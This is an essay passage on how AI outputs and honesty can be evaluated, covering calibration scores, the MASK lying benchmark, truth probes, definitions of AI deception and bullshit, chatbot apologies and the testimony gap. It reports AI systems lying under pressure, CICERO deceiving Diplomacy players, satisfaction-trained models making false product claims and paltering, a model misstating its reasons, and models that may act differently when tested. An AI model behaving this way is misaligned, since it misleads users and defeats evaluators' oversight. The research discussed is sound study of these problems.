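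Suppose a system makes ten claims, of which seven are true. If it gives each claim a probability of 0.9, every true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and every false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. If it gives each claim 0.7, the score improves to (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. Giving each claim 0.5 also scores 0.25, so in this example the overconfident system scores the same as one whose probabilities give users no information.

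More generally, if a system always states the same probability p and a share q of its claims are true, its score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term penalizes bad calibration and is zero when p equals q. The remaining 0.21 in the example arises because the system gave true and false claims the same probability. It would have scored 0.01 if it had stated 0.9 for the seven true claims and 0.1 for the three false ones. A well-calibrated system can therefore still be of little help to a customer deciding about one pair of medicines.

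A tester can compute the score from the probability stated in the output and the actual outcome, without deciding whether that probability also expresses some inner state of confidence.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge in fields such as health, law, business and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it and refusals don't lower it. In late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67 on its "Max" setting, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest, at 4%.

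If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right, so when it didn't give the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon did so about one time in 25. A pharmacy might well prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it answers fewer questions correctly. But a low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model gets many answers right. A model that refused every question would score 0%, and the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B.

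Artificial Analysis keeps some of its benchmark questions private to test whether models do well because their training data included the public ones. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public ones. A model's score on these questions is therefore decent evidence that it will answer similar questions equally well, even if it never gives its reasons. The score is much weaker evidence of how the model will answer in a long conversation where a worried customer pushes for a particular answer.

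### A theorem signed by Claude

In December 2026, mathematicians could settle an AI system's claim concerning the invariant subspace problem about as conclusively as anyone can settle anything. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way, and an invariant subspace is a smaller space within it that the rule maps into itself. For example, when a globe rotates, its axis is an invariant subspace because it stays in place. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space. Such a Hilbert space is roughly ordinary geometry extended to infinitely many dimensions.

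*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that on 14 November an internal Anthropic research model found a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. The proof constructs an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude to improve the writing. On 2 December Anthropic published the proof in a five-page paper signed "Claude, Anthropic".

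The paper came with a version of its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the steps before it. It leaves no step unproved and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two outside checking programs accepted the main theorems. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof from its source files that passed three separate checkers. As a test, the auditors made the theorem false by dropping the requirement that the subspace be closed, and Lean rejected the proof.

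People still had to compare the theorem in Lean with the theorem in the paper, because no program checks that they are the same. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports, Anthropic itself listed the differences. For example, the Lean version takes a limit in a weaker sense, and one estimate has an extra factor of two. Go Check Yourself unpacked the definitions one by one and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in the 1980s for the more general class of Banach spaces. All this work concerns what the claim means, so it belongs to premise 1, but nobody had to ask what Claude meant by the symbols, because Lean's library defines them.

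The problem's history also shows how little an author's sincerity adds to the case for a claim. In January 2013 the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes. They surely believed it. A few days later a gap came to light that they couldn't close, and they withdrew the paper. In 2023 Enflo also claimed that the answer was yes, which the counterexample rules out.

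Few claims can be settled by a proof. The evidence for a claim about drug interactions, for example, is less conclusive, but it would be the same evidence if a human pharmacist had made the claim.

### How researchers attribute beliefs

Measuring beliefs could still be worthwhile, because the same false sentence can have different causes. The pharmacy's chatbot may have lacked any information linking the two medicines to bleeding, or it may answer correctly when a pharmacist asks neutrally but wrongly when a customer has said she hopes to take the painkiller. Better drug data would help if the information was missing, but not if the customer's hopes changed the answer.

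Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test around this difference in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when it isn't under pressure to say something false, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. Their dataset has 1,500 examples, each built around a simple proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

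1. They give the model a "pressure prompt", written by people, in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as a more flattering press statement.
2. They ask the model about the same proposition three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions.
3. A second language model works out which answer each reply amounts to, and an ordinary program compares the answers.

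If the model's neutral answers vary, Ren and colleagues count it as having no belief on the matter. If the answers agree and the model contradicts them under pressure, they count the contradiction as a lie. Their definition of lying also requires an intention that the audience accept the statement, but they don't measure this. They chose scenarios in which somebody would plausibly use the text to deceive, and used these scenarios as a proxy for the intention.

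Among the ten models in Ren and colleagues' main list, which date from 2024 and early 2025, the rate of lying by this measure ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The researchers also compared 27 models by how much computation was used to train them. Models trained with more computation gave more correct answers to the neutral questions (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but tended to have lower honesty scores (−0.60), so greater knowledge did not come with more consistency under pressure. The measurements are reasonably reliable, since people who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automatic verdict in 86.4% of cases.

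Scores have since gone up. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an honesty score of about 72 and the top model has 96.28. However, the score counts everything that isn't a lie in a model's favour, including evasive replies and cases without a stable belief. These make up roughly 25 to 35% of the results, so the top model stated its belief in at most about 71% of the examples. A model could also improve its score by answering less consistently when it isn't under pressure.

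In 27% of those unpublished examples, the testers ask no belief questions. The model's instructions contain the relevant facts, and the test only compares the model's reply with those facts. In the other examples, the test compares the model's outputs with one another. Someone who denied that language models believe anything could accept every number and call the result "consistency under pressure". Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute about whether models believe things in the human sense, but they use the word "belief" partly because a belief should show up in many tasks. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also name Paris as the destination when someone in the south of France asks how to get to the capital.

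But the neutral answer may not be the right one to treat as the model's belief. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the beliefs of language models depend on context far more than those of people or animals, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an invitation to play a role. When an answer changes under pressure, it is hard to tell whether the prompt changed the belief, started a piece of role-play, or gave the model a reason to mislead. Ren and colleagues tried to limit the problem by leaving out obvious fiction and prompts that offer "new evidence". Still, some of their prompts assign the model a persona, and a model that plays a dishonest press officer may be acting rather than lying, though someone who relies on the press statement is misled either way.

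### Reading a model's internal states

Other researchers look for beliefs inside the model. As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to extract information from these numbers. To build a probe for truth, they run the language model on many sentences they know are true or false and record the activations, x, at one layer. They then look for weights w and a constant b such that w·x + b is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones, and test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on.

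Probes have found a surprising amount of information inside language models. Ren and colleagues cite work on Othello-GPT, a model trained on records of moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. But a successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the model. The probe may have detected something that merely correlates with truth in the sentences it was trained on, such as how often people repeat them online, or the language model may carry the information without using it.

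Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, and warn against relying on any of them in isolation. Applied to the pharmacy's chatbot, they come to roughly this:

- Accuracy: the state should generally match the facts, so that a probe gives "true" for "Warfarin thins the blood".
- Coherence: the readings should fit together, so that a probe doesn't give "true" both for "These are safe together" and for "These are dangerous together".
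- Uniformity: the same probe should work across subjects, for geography as well as for medicines.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in producing its outputs, so that changing the state changes the answers.

A well-organised drug handbook could arguably meet the conditions of accuracy, coherence and uniformity. A system's use of a state would make that state resemble a belief, and researchers can test for use only by intervening. Ren and colleagues did something like this with two small models from the Llama 2 family. They computed the difference between a model's activations under prompts that called for honesty and prompts that called for dishonesty, then trained the model to shift its activations in the honest direction. Honesty scores rose by 6.6% for the smaller model and 13.1% for the larger, which suggests that the models use whatever the difference captures. But simply adding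 an instruction to be honest raised the scores by 12.2% and 8.8% respectively, and a general shift towards honesty isn't a belief about any particular fact.

### Interpreting behaviour, and quasi-beliefs

Many philosophers think we can find out what a system believes without looking inside it. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it makes good sense of what it does. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to react in ways that fit it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs according to all viable interpretationist theories and all viable dispositionalist theories that count only dispositions to behave. "Wide" dispositionalists also require dispositions to have conscious experiences, which leaves open whether language agents have beliefs.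 Some interpretationists add background conditions, and a sceptic could include consciousness or a body among them.

Other philosophers think a belief requires an internal structure that corresponds to the proposition believed, something like a sentence in a language of thought. For them, probes of a model's internal states are more relevant than its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein use evidence about both internal representations and dispositions to act to argue that language models have beliefs, though they concentrate on the representations and concede that the evidence about dispositions is not decisive. Whether a chatbot believes that two medicines are safe together therefore depends partly on which theory of belief is right, and the argument was meant to avoid that kind of dispute.

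The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to avoid it in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which describes chatbots as quasi-agents with "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes something if an interpreter can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing that thing. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only to introduce a new word, not as a theory of belief. Someone who thinks that only conscious beings have beliefs can therefore agree that the chatbot quasi-believes the combination is safe, and can predict that it will say the same to the next customer. The word is useful as long as nobody takes it to mean "not a real belief", because it is supposed to leave open whether the system really has beliefs.

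Chalmers's quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the model or the computer it runs on. If this is right, the pharmacy has thousands of quasi-believers on its website, and the one that misled the customer played no part in any other conversation. Anyone who wants to hold the system itself to account must then decide which of these things should answer for the sentence, and that is unclear. The view also limits what researchers learn from attributing a quasi-belief in a test, because their finding bears on other conversations only because the same model produces the replies in all of them.

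### Two systems that pass the same test

Suppose the pharmacy tests two chatbots on the same thousand questions about medicines, and both give the same correct answers. After the launch, chatbot A continues to answer correctly. But whenever the shop has too much of the painkiller in stock, chatbot B tells customers it is safe for them. B's instructions include the stock figures on the live website but did not during the test.

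By the definition that Ren and colleagues use, A and B had the same beliefs, since they gave the same answers when nothing pressed them to do otherwise. Knowing what B believed would therefore not have shown the pharmacy how the two systems differed. The pharmacy could have found the difference through measurement alone, by asking the thousand questions again with stock figures in the instructions.

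On the other hand, an evaluator has to think of including the stock figures. She could vary endlessly many features of a prompt, so she needs some idea of which ones matter. If she supposes that a chatbot has the right information but favours sales, she will look for situations in which the truth would cost the shop money, and she will expect correct answers whenever a pharmacist asks. If she supposes that it has false information about the painkiller, she will expect the same mistake everywhere. Attributing beliefs is a good way to arrive at such predictions, but attributing quasi-beliefs would work equally well, because the predictions are only about behaviour.

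Taking more measurements helps less if the system reacts to being measured. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted to fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Language models' output sometimes includes remarks that the prompt may be a test, and an artificial prompt may make such remarks more likely. Ren and colleagues had people write their pressure prompts partly because scenarios written by language models tend to contain placeholder names such as "John Doe", which can make them look like tests.

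A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as usual, just as a careful driver may drive no differently during her driving test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests varying how obvious it is that the model is being evaluated and checking whether its behaviour changes. This can be done without settling whether the model really suspects anything. It can't rule out that the model recognises even the most realistic test as a test.

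Volkswagen's trick came to light after researchers measured exhaust fumes on the road, and a pharmacy can similarly have a pharmacist check a sample of real conversations. But a sample can easily miss rare failures. If B gives false answers in one conversation out of 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one of them, and the pharmacy might not discover the fault until a customer is in hospital.

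Reading a model's internal states might help, since software can run a probe on every conversation. But to test a deception detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive. Whether a false statement is strategic deception or just a reflex depends on what the model believes, so researchers still have to attribute beliefs to it. A detector of false statements needs only examples that people have checked against the facts.

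Premise 2 still holds, because it is about whether a given claim is correct. Anyone with a drug handbook could show that B's first false answer was false when the customer read it. B's behaviour does undermine the inference from correct answers in a test to correct answers in use, but the premise doesn't guarantee that inference for chatbots or for people.

### Forecasts and contested judgements

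Some claims can't be checked when people need to rely on them. A chatbot might give a 70% chance that a medicine will be in short supply by March. If no shortage occurs, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because things with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. A Brier score over many such forecasts will show whether the system is well calibrated, but only once the outcomes are known, which is too late for a pharmacist who has to order stock in January.

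The pharmacist can still find fault with some forecasts before the outcome is known. Suppose the chatbot tells one colleague that the chance of a shortage is 0.7 and another that the chance of no shortage is 0.5. These add up to more than 1, so they can't both be right. Their squared errors also add up to more than those of 0.6 and 0.4 would, whether the shortage happens (0.34 against 0.32) or not (0.74 against 0.72). The pharmacist can also ask whether the forecast took account of what was already known, such as a factory closure in the news, much as she would when testing for a negligent falsehood.

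Judgements such as "This medicine is worth its price" are harder to check, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the judgement. MASK leaves out subjective and widely debated claims, so a high score on it is no evidence of how a system handles them. Evans and colleagues worry that an official body ruling on such claims would make mistakes, and that political interests could capture it and use it for censorship or propaganda. Even a well-meaning body might stop opinion from moving on after the rules were written. They would therefore use truthfulness standards against egregious falsehoods, not to make AI systems agree, and would let the systems put forward unconventional views. They also think adjudicators shouldn't be tied too closely to their own past rulings.

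Premise 2 may not hold for some of these judgements. Expressivists in ethics think a sentence like "It is unfair to charge this much" expresses an attitude of the speaker, such as disapproval, rather than describing the world. If they are right, the world alone doesn't make the sentence correct, and a system without attitudes would have nothing to express with it. But people usually support such judgements with factual claims. If the chatbot says the medicine is worth its price because it halves the risk of a stroke, a pharmacist can at least look up that figure.

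## Lies, apologies and reports about oneself

A drug handbook can show that the pharmacy chatbot's "Yes, you can safely take these together" was false, but not that the chatbot lied or that its later "I'm so sorry" was sincere, because those judgements seem to be about the speaker's mind. Premise 2, that an output's correctness depends on the world and not on the speaker's mind, is therefore weakest for accusations of dishonesty, apologies, and a system's statements about itself.

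### Lying without beliefs

*Lying and Deception* sets out the standard philosophical definition, on which a person lies if she says something she believes to be false with the intent to deceive. The statement itself can be true, so a pharmacist who wrongly thinks two medicines are dangerous together lies if she calls them safe to make a sale. Some philosophers drop the intent to deceive, since a thief who denies a theft that the whole court has watched on video seems to lie without hoping to fool anyone. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes Roy Sorensen's broader definition, that "lying is just asserting what one does not believe".

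Park and colleagues want a definition of AI deception that doesn't depend on whether the system has beliefs. They define it as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. That outcome is whatever the system's training or design promotes, such as winning a game or pleasing users. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as their paper, adds that the deception must benefit the system.

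One of Park and colleagues' main examples is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO can't have made England an honest promise and dropped it later, because the plan with Germany came first, as anyone can check in the transcript. In another game, after an outage took it offline for ten minutes, CICERO explained its absence by saying that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, which anyone can tell is false without a theory of belief.

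*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that distinguishes between the definitions. A language model played a shop assistant, and a user who could see only the prices asked about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. The researchers told the model that the cheapest product had the feature, that the product lacked it, or nothing about the feature. They tested a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after further training that rewarded it for satisfying users. When told nothing, the model claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When told that the product lacked the feature, it still made the claim 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% afterwards.

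In the cases where the assistant had no information, it presumably has no belief about whether a particular phone supports 5G, even if it has beliefs about other things. It therefore doesn't say anything it believes to be false, so on the standard definition it isn't lying. On Sorensen's definition it is lying, provided that its output is an assertion. On Park and colleagues' definition it deceives whether or not it has beliefs, because its claims regularly mislead shoppers as a result of the reward for satisfying them. But if the phone happens to support 5G, the shopper who asked ends up with a true belief. Although a person can lie just once, Park and colleagues' definition of deception fits a pattern of conversations better than any single one.

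Park and colleagues' definition may also be too broad. They count imitation as deception, as when a model trained on human writing repeats the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but a person who repeats the myth in good faith is only mistaken. Thormann (2026) instead defines strategic deception through belief-like attitudes, to pick out a form relevant to large-scale risks. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* goes further, holding that an agent without beliefs can't really mislead anyone. A shop can check whether its assistant misleads customers without establishing whether it has such attitudes. They matter more to someone who fears that a system will change its methods once people start checking, because a system with a plan to deceive would do that, while one repeating a habit from training might not.

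Speakers can also deceive by saying only true things, which researchers call paltering. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an assistant says that a fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out the high risks. Training for satisfaction increased paltering by 57.8% in the shopping test, though only by about 7.9% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. Paltering lowered a measure of how well users' purchases served them by an average of 0.49 before the training and 0.89 after it. After the training, it was the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked.

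Checking an assistant's sentences one by one against the facts will miss paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. A detector that looks inside the model for signs of falsehood may miss it too. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) criticizes such detectors for assuming that all deception is lying, and reports that some openly available models reliably deceive without stating anything false. But Liang and colleagues found the harm by looking at what people bought, without deciding what the assistant intended.

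### Bullshit and indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted the liar, who opposes the truth, with the bullshitter, who pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Frankfurt holds that the bullshitter needn't deceive anyone about the facts but must try to deceive them about "his enterprise" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*). The politician wants the crowd to think he is telling them how things are.

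Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. As Wyatt explains in *Output first*, they call an utterance bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his aims, and "soft" if he doesn't. They conclude that language models produce at least soft bullshit, and perhaps hard bullshit, depending on whether models have intentions.

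Whether soft bullshit requires a mental state depends on what "indifferent to the truth" means. It can describe an attitude, as with a student who hasn't done the reading and doesn't care whether her answer is right, or merely the absence of concern, which is true even of a stone because it has no attitudes. Fisher points out that Hicks, Humphries and Slater rely on the second sense, so they need some other reason why stones that happen to spell "hi" on a beach aren't bullshitting. The obvious reason is that stones aren't speakers, but if a speaker must have intentions, a mindless chatbot isn't a speaker either.

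Fisher describes bullshitting in terms of what the system does. A language model bullshits if it answers a request for facts with a statement it hasn't first assessed for truth. In October 2023, ChatGPT answered a prompt about the former prime minister John Major falling into a pond with a detailed story. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of the incident. Fisher suspects that it had begun to check its possible outputs. Engineers can find out whether a system compares its drafts with a reliable source, so on this account they can determine whether it bullshits without a theory of mind.

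Wyatt defines bullshit by looking only at the output. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. By this definition, a language model's list of five articles that don't exist is bullshit, but its critical report that helps an author improve a paper is not. This improves on the account from Hicks, Humphries and Slater, which implies that both are bullshit because a language model produced them. But Wyatt's definition also implies that a careful pharmacist produces bullshit when a misprint in her handbook leads her to give a useless answer. Wyatt would say that she isn't bullshitting unless her way of answering produces bullshit more often than not. By that standard, a chatbot that invents four answers in every ten isn't bullshitting either.

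Liang and colleagues stay closer to Frankfurt by measuring indifference itself. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record p, the probability it gives to the statement being true. They also record y, which is 1 if the model claims in conversation that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y over many statements. A model that claims what it finds probable has an r near 1, and a consistent liar, which claims what it finds improbable, has an r near −1. Both score near 0, because what they say depends on what they find probable. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its probabilities scores near 1. Training for user satisfaction raised the index by 0.285.

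Liang and colleagues call p the model's "internal belief". As with the MASK scores, someone who rejects that word can still accept the finding that training weakened the link between the model's claims and its own probabilities. So a charge of indifference to truth can be checked without assuming that the indifference is a mental state. But the index can't measure contempt for the truth, which is much of what people resent in a human bullshitter.

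### What a chatbot's apology can do

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a user who began a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood the frustration, and that the user's trust was important to it. It then asked what the topic had been, so it could not have known when it apologized whether it had made a mistake.

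Magnus and colleagues compare a chatbot's apologies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve typical features, including that the person apologising admits the facts, accepts blame that is really hers, names the principle she violated, commits herself to making amends and not doing it again, and feels sorrow or guilt. The recorded message "We apologize for the delay", played to a customer on hold, has almost none of these. Magnus and colleagues think the same is true of a chatbot's apology, however well it fits the occasion.

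Magnus and colleagues give several reasons. An apology is an act, like an umpire's call, so it takes more than the beliefs that an assertion requires. It also requires attitudes about oneself, which a system doesn't acquire just by learning to write "I" from other people's sentences. And an apology repairs a relationship only if the person apologising can change her behaviour on purpose and keep a commitment. Many chatbots carry nothing over from one conversation to the next, and a later improvement needn't come from any decision that the apology expressed. The point about memory is the most likely to become outdated, since, as they recognise, some systems already draw on earlier conversations.

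Magnus and colleagues also reject the idea that users could pretend the apology is real. In Mallory's theory, people can learn about medicines or capital cities by pretending that a chatbot is asserting something. They would learn only about an imaginary character by pretending that it is sorry. Magnus and colleagues allow an exception for a better chatbot whose apologies would carry information because it apologised more strongly for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none.

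The pharmacy could test for that. It could have staff complain about 200 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, and count the apologies. If the chatbot apologised equally often in both groups, its apologies would say nothing about whether it had made a mistake. Staff could check other functions of an apology in similar ways:

- Admitting the error: does the reply identify the false sentence and say what is wrong with it, or does it only regret "any confusion"?
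- Repairing it: does the reply give the right information and tell the customer to speak to a doctor, and does anyone pay for the harm?
- Not repeating it: does the chatbot give the same wrong answer to the next customer who asks?

A chatbot can admit an error on its own and partly repair it, but somebody with money has to pay any compensation. Whether it repeats the error may depend entirely on the software firm, because one customer's complaint doesn't normally change the model that answers the next customer. If the chatbot promises to be more careful but nobody has changed anything, the promise is empty, and the pharmacy can show this by asking the question again. Nobody can check remorse in this way. Remorse matters less to a customer who wants the advice corrected than to one who wants somebody to recognise that they wronged her.

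### "I believe", "I am certain" and "I feel"

Premise 2 doesn't cover reports of the speaker's own mental state. But a sentence like "I believe these are safe" is often a softened claim about medicines. When it is, the handbook is still relevant.

Such reports can clash with claims, as in "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", an absurdity that philosophers call Moore's paradox. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models recognise this absurdity. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". They asked 12 models whether someone who sincerely said each resulting sentence would be making sense. Eleven of the models were openly available and varied in size, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5.

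Nearly all the models ranked the sentences as people do, with the paradoxical one between the ordinary sentence and the contradiction. Rewording the paradoxical sentence generally didn't make them accept it more often, so they hadn't simply memorised a string of words. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment, acceptance of the paradoxical sentence rose by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 without it, while acceptance of the ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points.

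Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about what a speaker in Robin's position would say. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had and what she believed. Each model rated how likely she was to say a given sentence in each situation, and separately how likely each situation was if she had said it. If a listener reasons about speakers, the two sets of ratings should be related by

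P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

So the listener should consider only situations in which, by the model's own ratings, a speaker would say the sentence.

Most models failed this test. As speakers, most of them came closest to the rule "Assert only what you believe". If Robin had engineering evidence that a glass walkway was safe but couldn't believe it, they answered that she would say it wasn't safe. As listeners, many of the same models answered that she might well say the paradoxical sentence. Such mismatches became more common with reasoning switched on. Some models usually mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

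All the questions were about Robin, so the study didn't test what models report about themselves, but it does undermine one argument about such reports. If the pharmacy's chatbot never writes "These are safe, but I don't believe it", it may only have learned that such sentences sound wrong, so their absence is poor evidence that it believes what it writes. The largest commercial models may do better, though the gap appeared in all four model families that Zheng and colleagues tested.

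To check a self-report directly, researchers need something in the system to compare it with. For "I am certain", they could use the probability that the model gives to its answer. Liang and colleagues made a similar comparison for claims about products, and found that after training for satisfaction the model made claims much more often even when its own probability was low. Researchers could test directly whether a model says "I am certain" more often when that probability is 0.95 than when it is 0.6. If it did, the phrase would be useful to a customer even if the model had never felt certain of anything.

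Researchers can also check some reports about why a system gave an answer. Park and colleagues describe a model that had to identify the culprit in a crime and gave an elaborate explanation for its choice. Measurements showed that it had chosen by race. Magnus and colleagues quote Google's Gemini, which had written a story about a male surgeon and, when the user objected, replied that this was "a subconscious bias on my part". There is no known way to look for a subconscious in Gemini, but anyone could test for the bias by requesting a thousand stories about surgeons and counting how many of the surgeons are men.

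No similar substitute exists for "I feel terrible about this". Researchers could train a probe to predict when a model will write such a sentence, but to show that the probe detected a feeling, they would need cases where they already knew the model had one.

### What the restated accusations leave out

Suppose the customer's daughter says that the chatbot lied to her mother. She could say instead that the chatbot tells customers the painkiller is safe when the shop has too much of it, but gives pharmacists the correct answer. Transcripts can prove this accusation because it is about outputs. She can also replace "It was bullshitting" with "It answered without checking", and "It isn't really sorry" with "It will tell the next customer the same thing". The replacements are often more useful to the pharmacy because each describes a problem that somebody can fix.

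But they leave out the difference between being misled and being wronged. People resent a lie partly because the liar knew better and chose to use them, while a good-faith mistake is usually some excuse. The restated accusation is the same whether the chatbot is a schemer or a badly trained program, so we can't tell from it whether resentment is fair or the excuse applies. Some legal claims, including many in defamation, also depend on fault. If a manager told the software firm to favour overstocked medicines, the daughter may still be able to resent the manager, because nobody doubts that the manager has beliefs and intentions.

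## The objection that only a responsible agent can assert

The customer's daughter can resent a manager who told the software firm to favour overstocked medicines, because a manager is a responsible agent. Some philosophers think assertion also requires responsibility, so that nothing can make a claim unless others can hold it responsible for the claim. The argument's third premise is that challenge, defence and retraction are public performances. If these philosophers are right, that premise is incomplete, because a performance would count as a defence or a retraction only if the speaker were responsible.

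### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, give a full version of the objection, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Asserting something is an action.
2. An action is something for which others can hold the agent responsible.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
4. So a machine can't assert anything.
5. A speaker's assertion gives hearers a reason for belief because the speaker is responsible for it. So a machine's outputs, taken alone, give nobody a reason to believe anything.

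Sparrow and Flenady call the result a "testimony gap", by analogy with the responsibility gap, in which someone ought to be answerable for what a machine does but nobody meets the conditions. In the pharmacy's case, a testimony gap would mean that the chatbot never told the customer anything, and that she had a reason to believe its "yes" only if some person had vouched for it. They therefore reject the strong conclusion, that the system itself can be accountable, but their view fits well with the weak one, that somebody can be accountable for what the system says.

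For step 3, they rely on wide agreement. They quote some writers who think computers have no mental states and others who think computers are simply tools, and they point out that any of these reasons is enough to support the step.

Step 2 is less secure, because "responsible" can mean two things. If a six-year-old says that the cat is in the garden, her father can ask how she knows, and she has to take it back if the cat turns out to be upstairs. Yet few people regard a six-year-old as a full moral agent. Being responsible for a claim, in the sense of having to defend or retract it, seems to require less than being a fit target for blame or punishment. If so, showing that machines aren't moral agents doesn't show that they can't assert. Sparrow and Flenady need a theory that connects the two kinds of responsibility, and they take one from the American philosopher Robert Brandom.

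### Brandom's scorekeepers and the parrot

Brandom's theory of meaning starts from inference, whereas many others start from representation, the idea that words and thoughts have content because they stand for things. On his theory, a person understands "copper" if she grasps what follows from calling something copper and what this rules out. An object made wholly of copper conducts electricity, for instance, and isn't made wholly of aluminium. A person can still say that an object is made wholly of both metals, but she ought not to, and Brandom thinks that this "ought" is part of what gives her words their content. The theory attracts people who study false outputs, because a language model may refer to the right drug and still produce a false sentence about it. For this reason, Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* draws on Brandom's approach to turn from reference to assertion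 and commitment.

Suppose a pharmacist tells a customer that two drugs are safe together. In Brandom's terms, she commits herself to that claim and to whatever follows from it. She is entitled to the claim if she can back it up, perhaps from a handbook. Her hearers keep track of both her commitments and her entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. The customer may treat her as committed and entitled, while a colleague who has just read a new safety warning treats her as committed but no longer entitled. She also keeps score on them, so if the customer mentions an allergy and later denies having one, she can ask which is true.

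Commitments and entitlements are social statuses, and Brandom thinks they depend on mutual recognition. Sparrow and Flenady explain this with his example of a chess player. Someone may consider herself good at chess, but whether she has that standing depends on players whose judgement she accepts. Similarly, a speaker has authority over her hearers only if she accepts their authority to contest what she says.

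Brandom also treats claims and deeds as the same kind of commitment. A two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run, hasn't grasped what follows from the sentence, including what to do. This is how Sparrow and Flenady connect assertion with agency in general.

Brandom's best-known example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. It responds differently to red things than to other things, but it isn't applying the concept of red. A person who says "That is red" is committed to the thing being coloured and not green, but the parrot doesn't understand that anything follows from what it squawks. Brandom compares it to a measuring instrument, which labels things without describing them. Sparrow and Flenady think AI systems' outputs are like the parrot's squawks and have no conceptual content.

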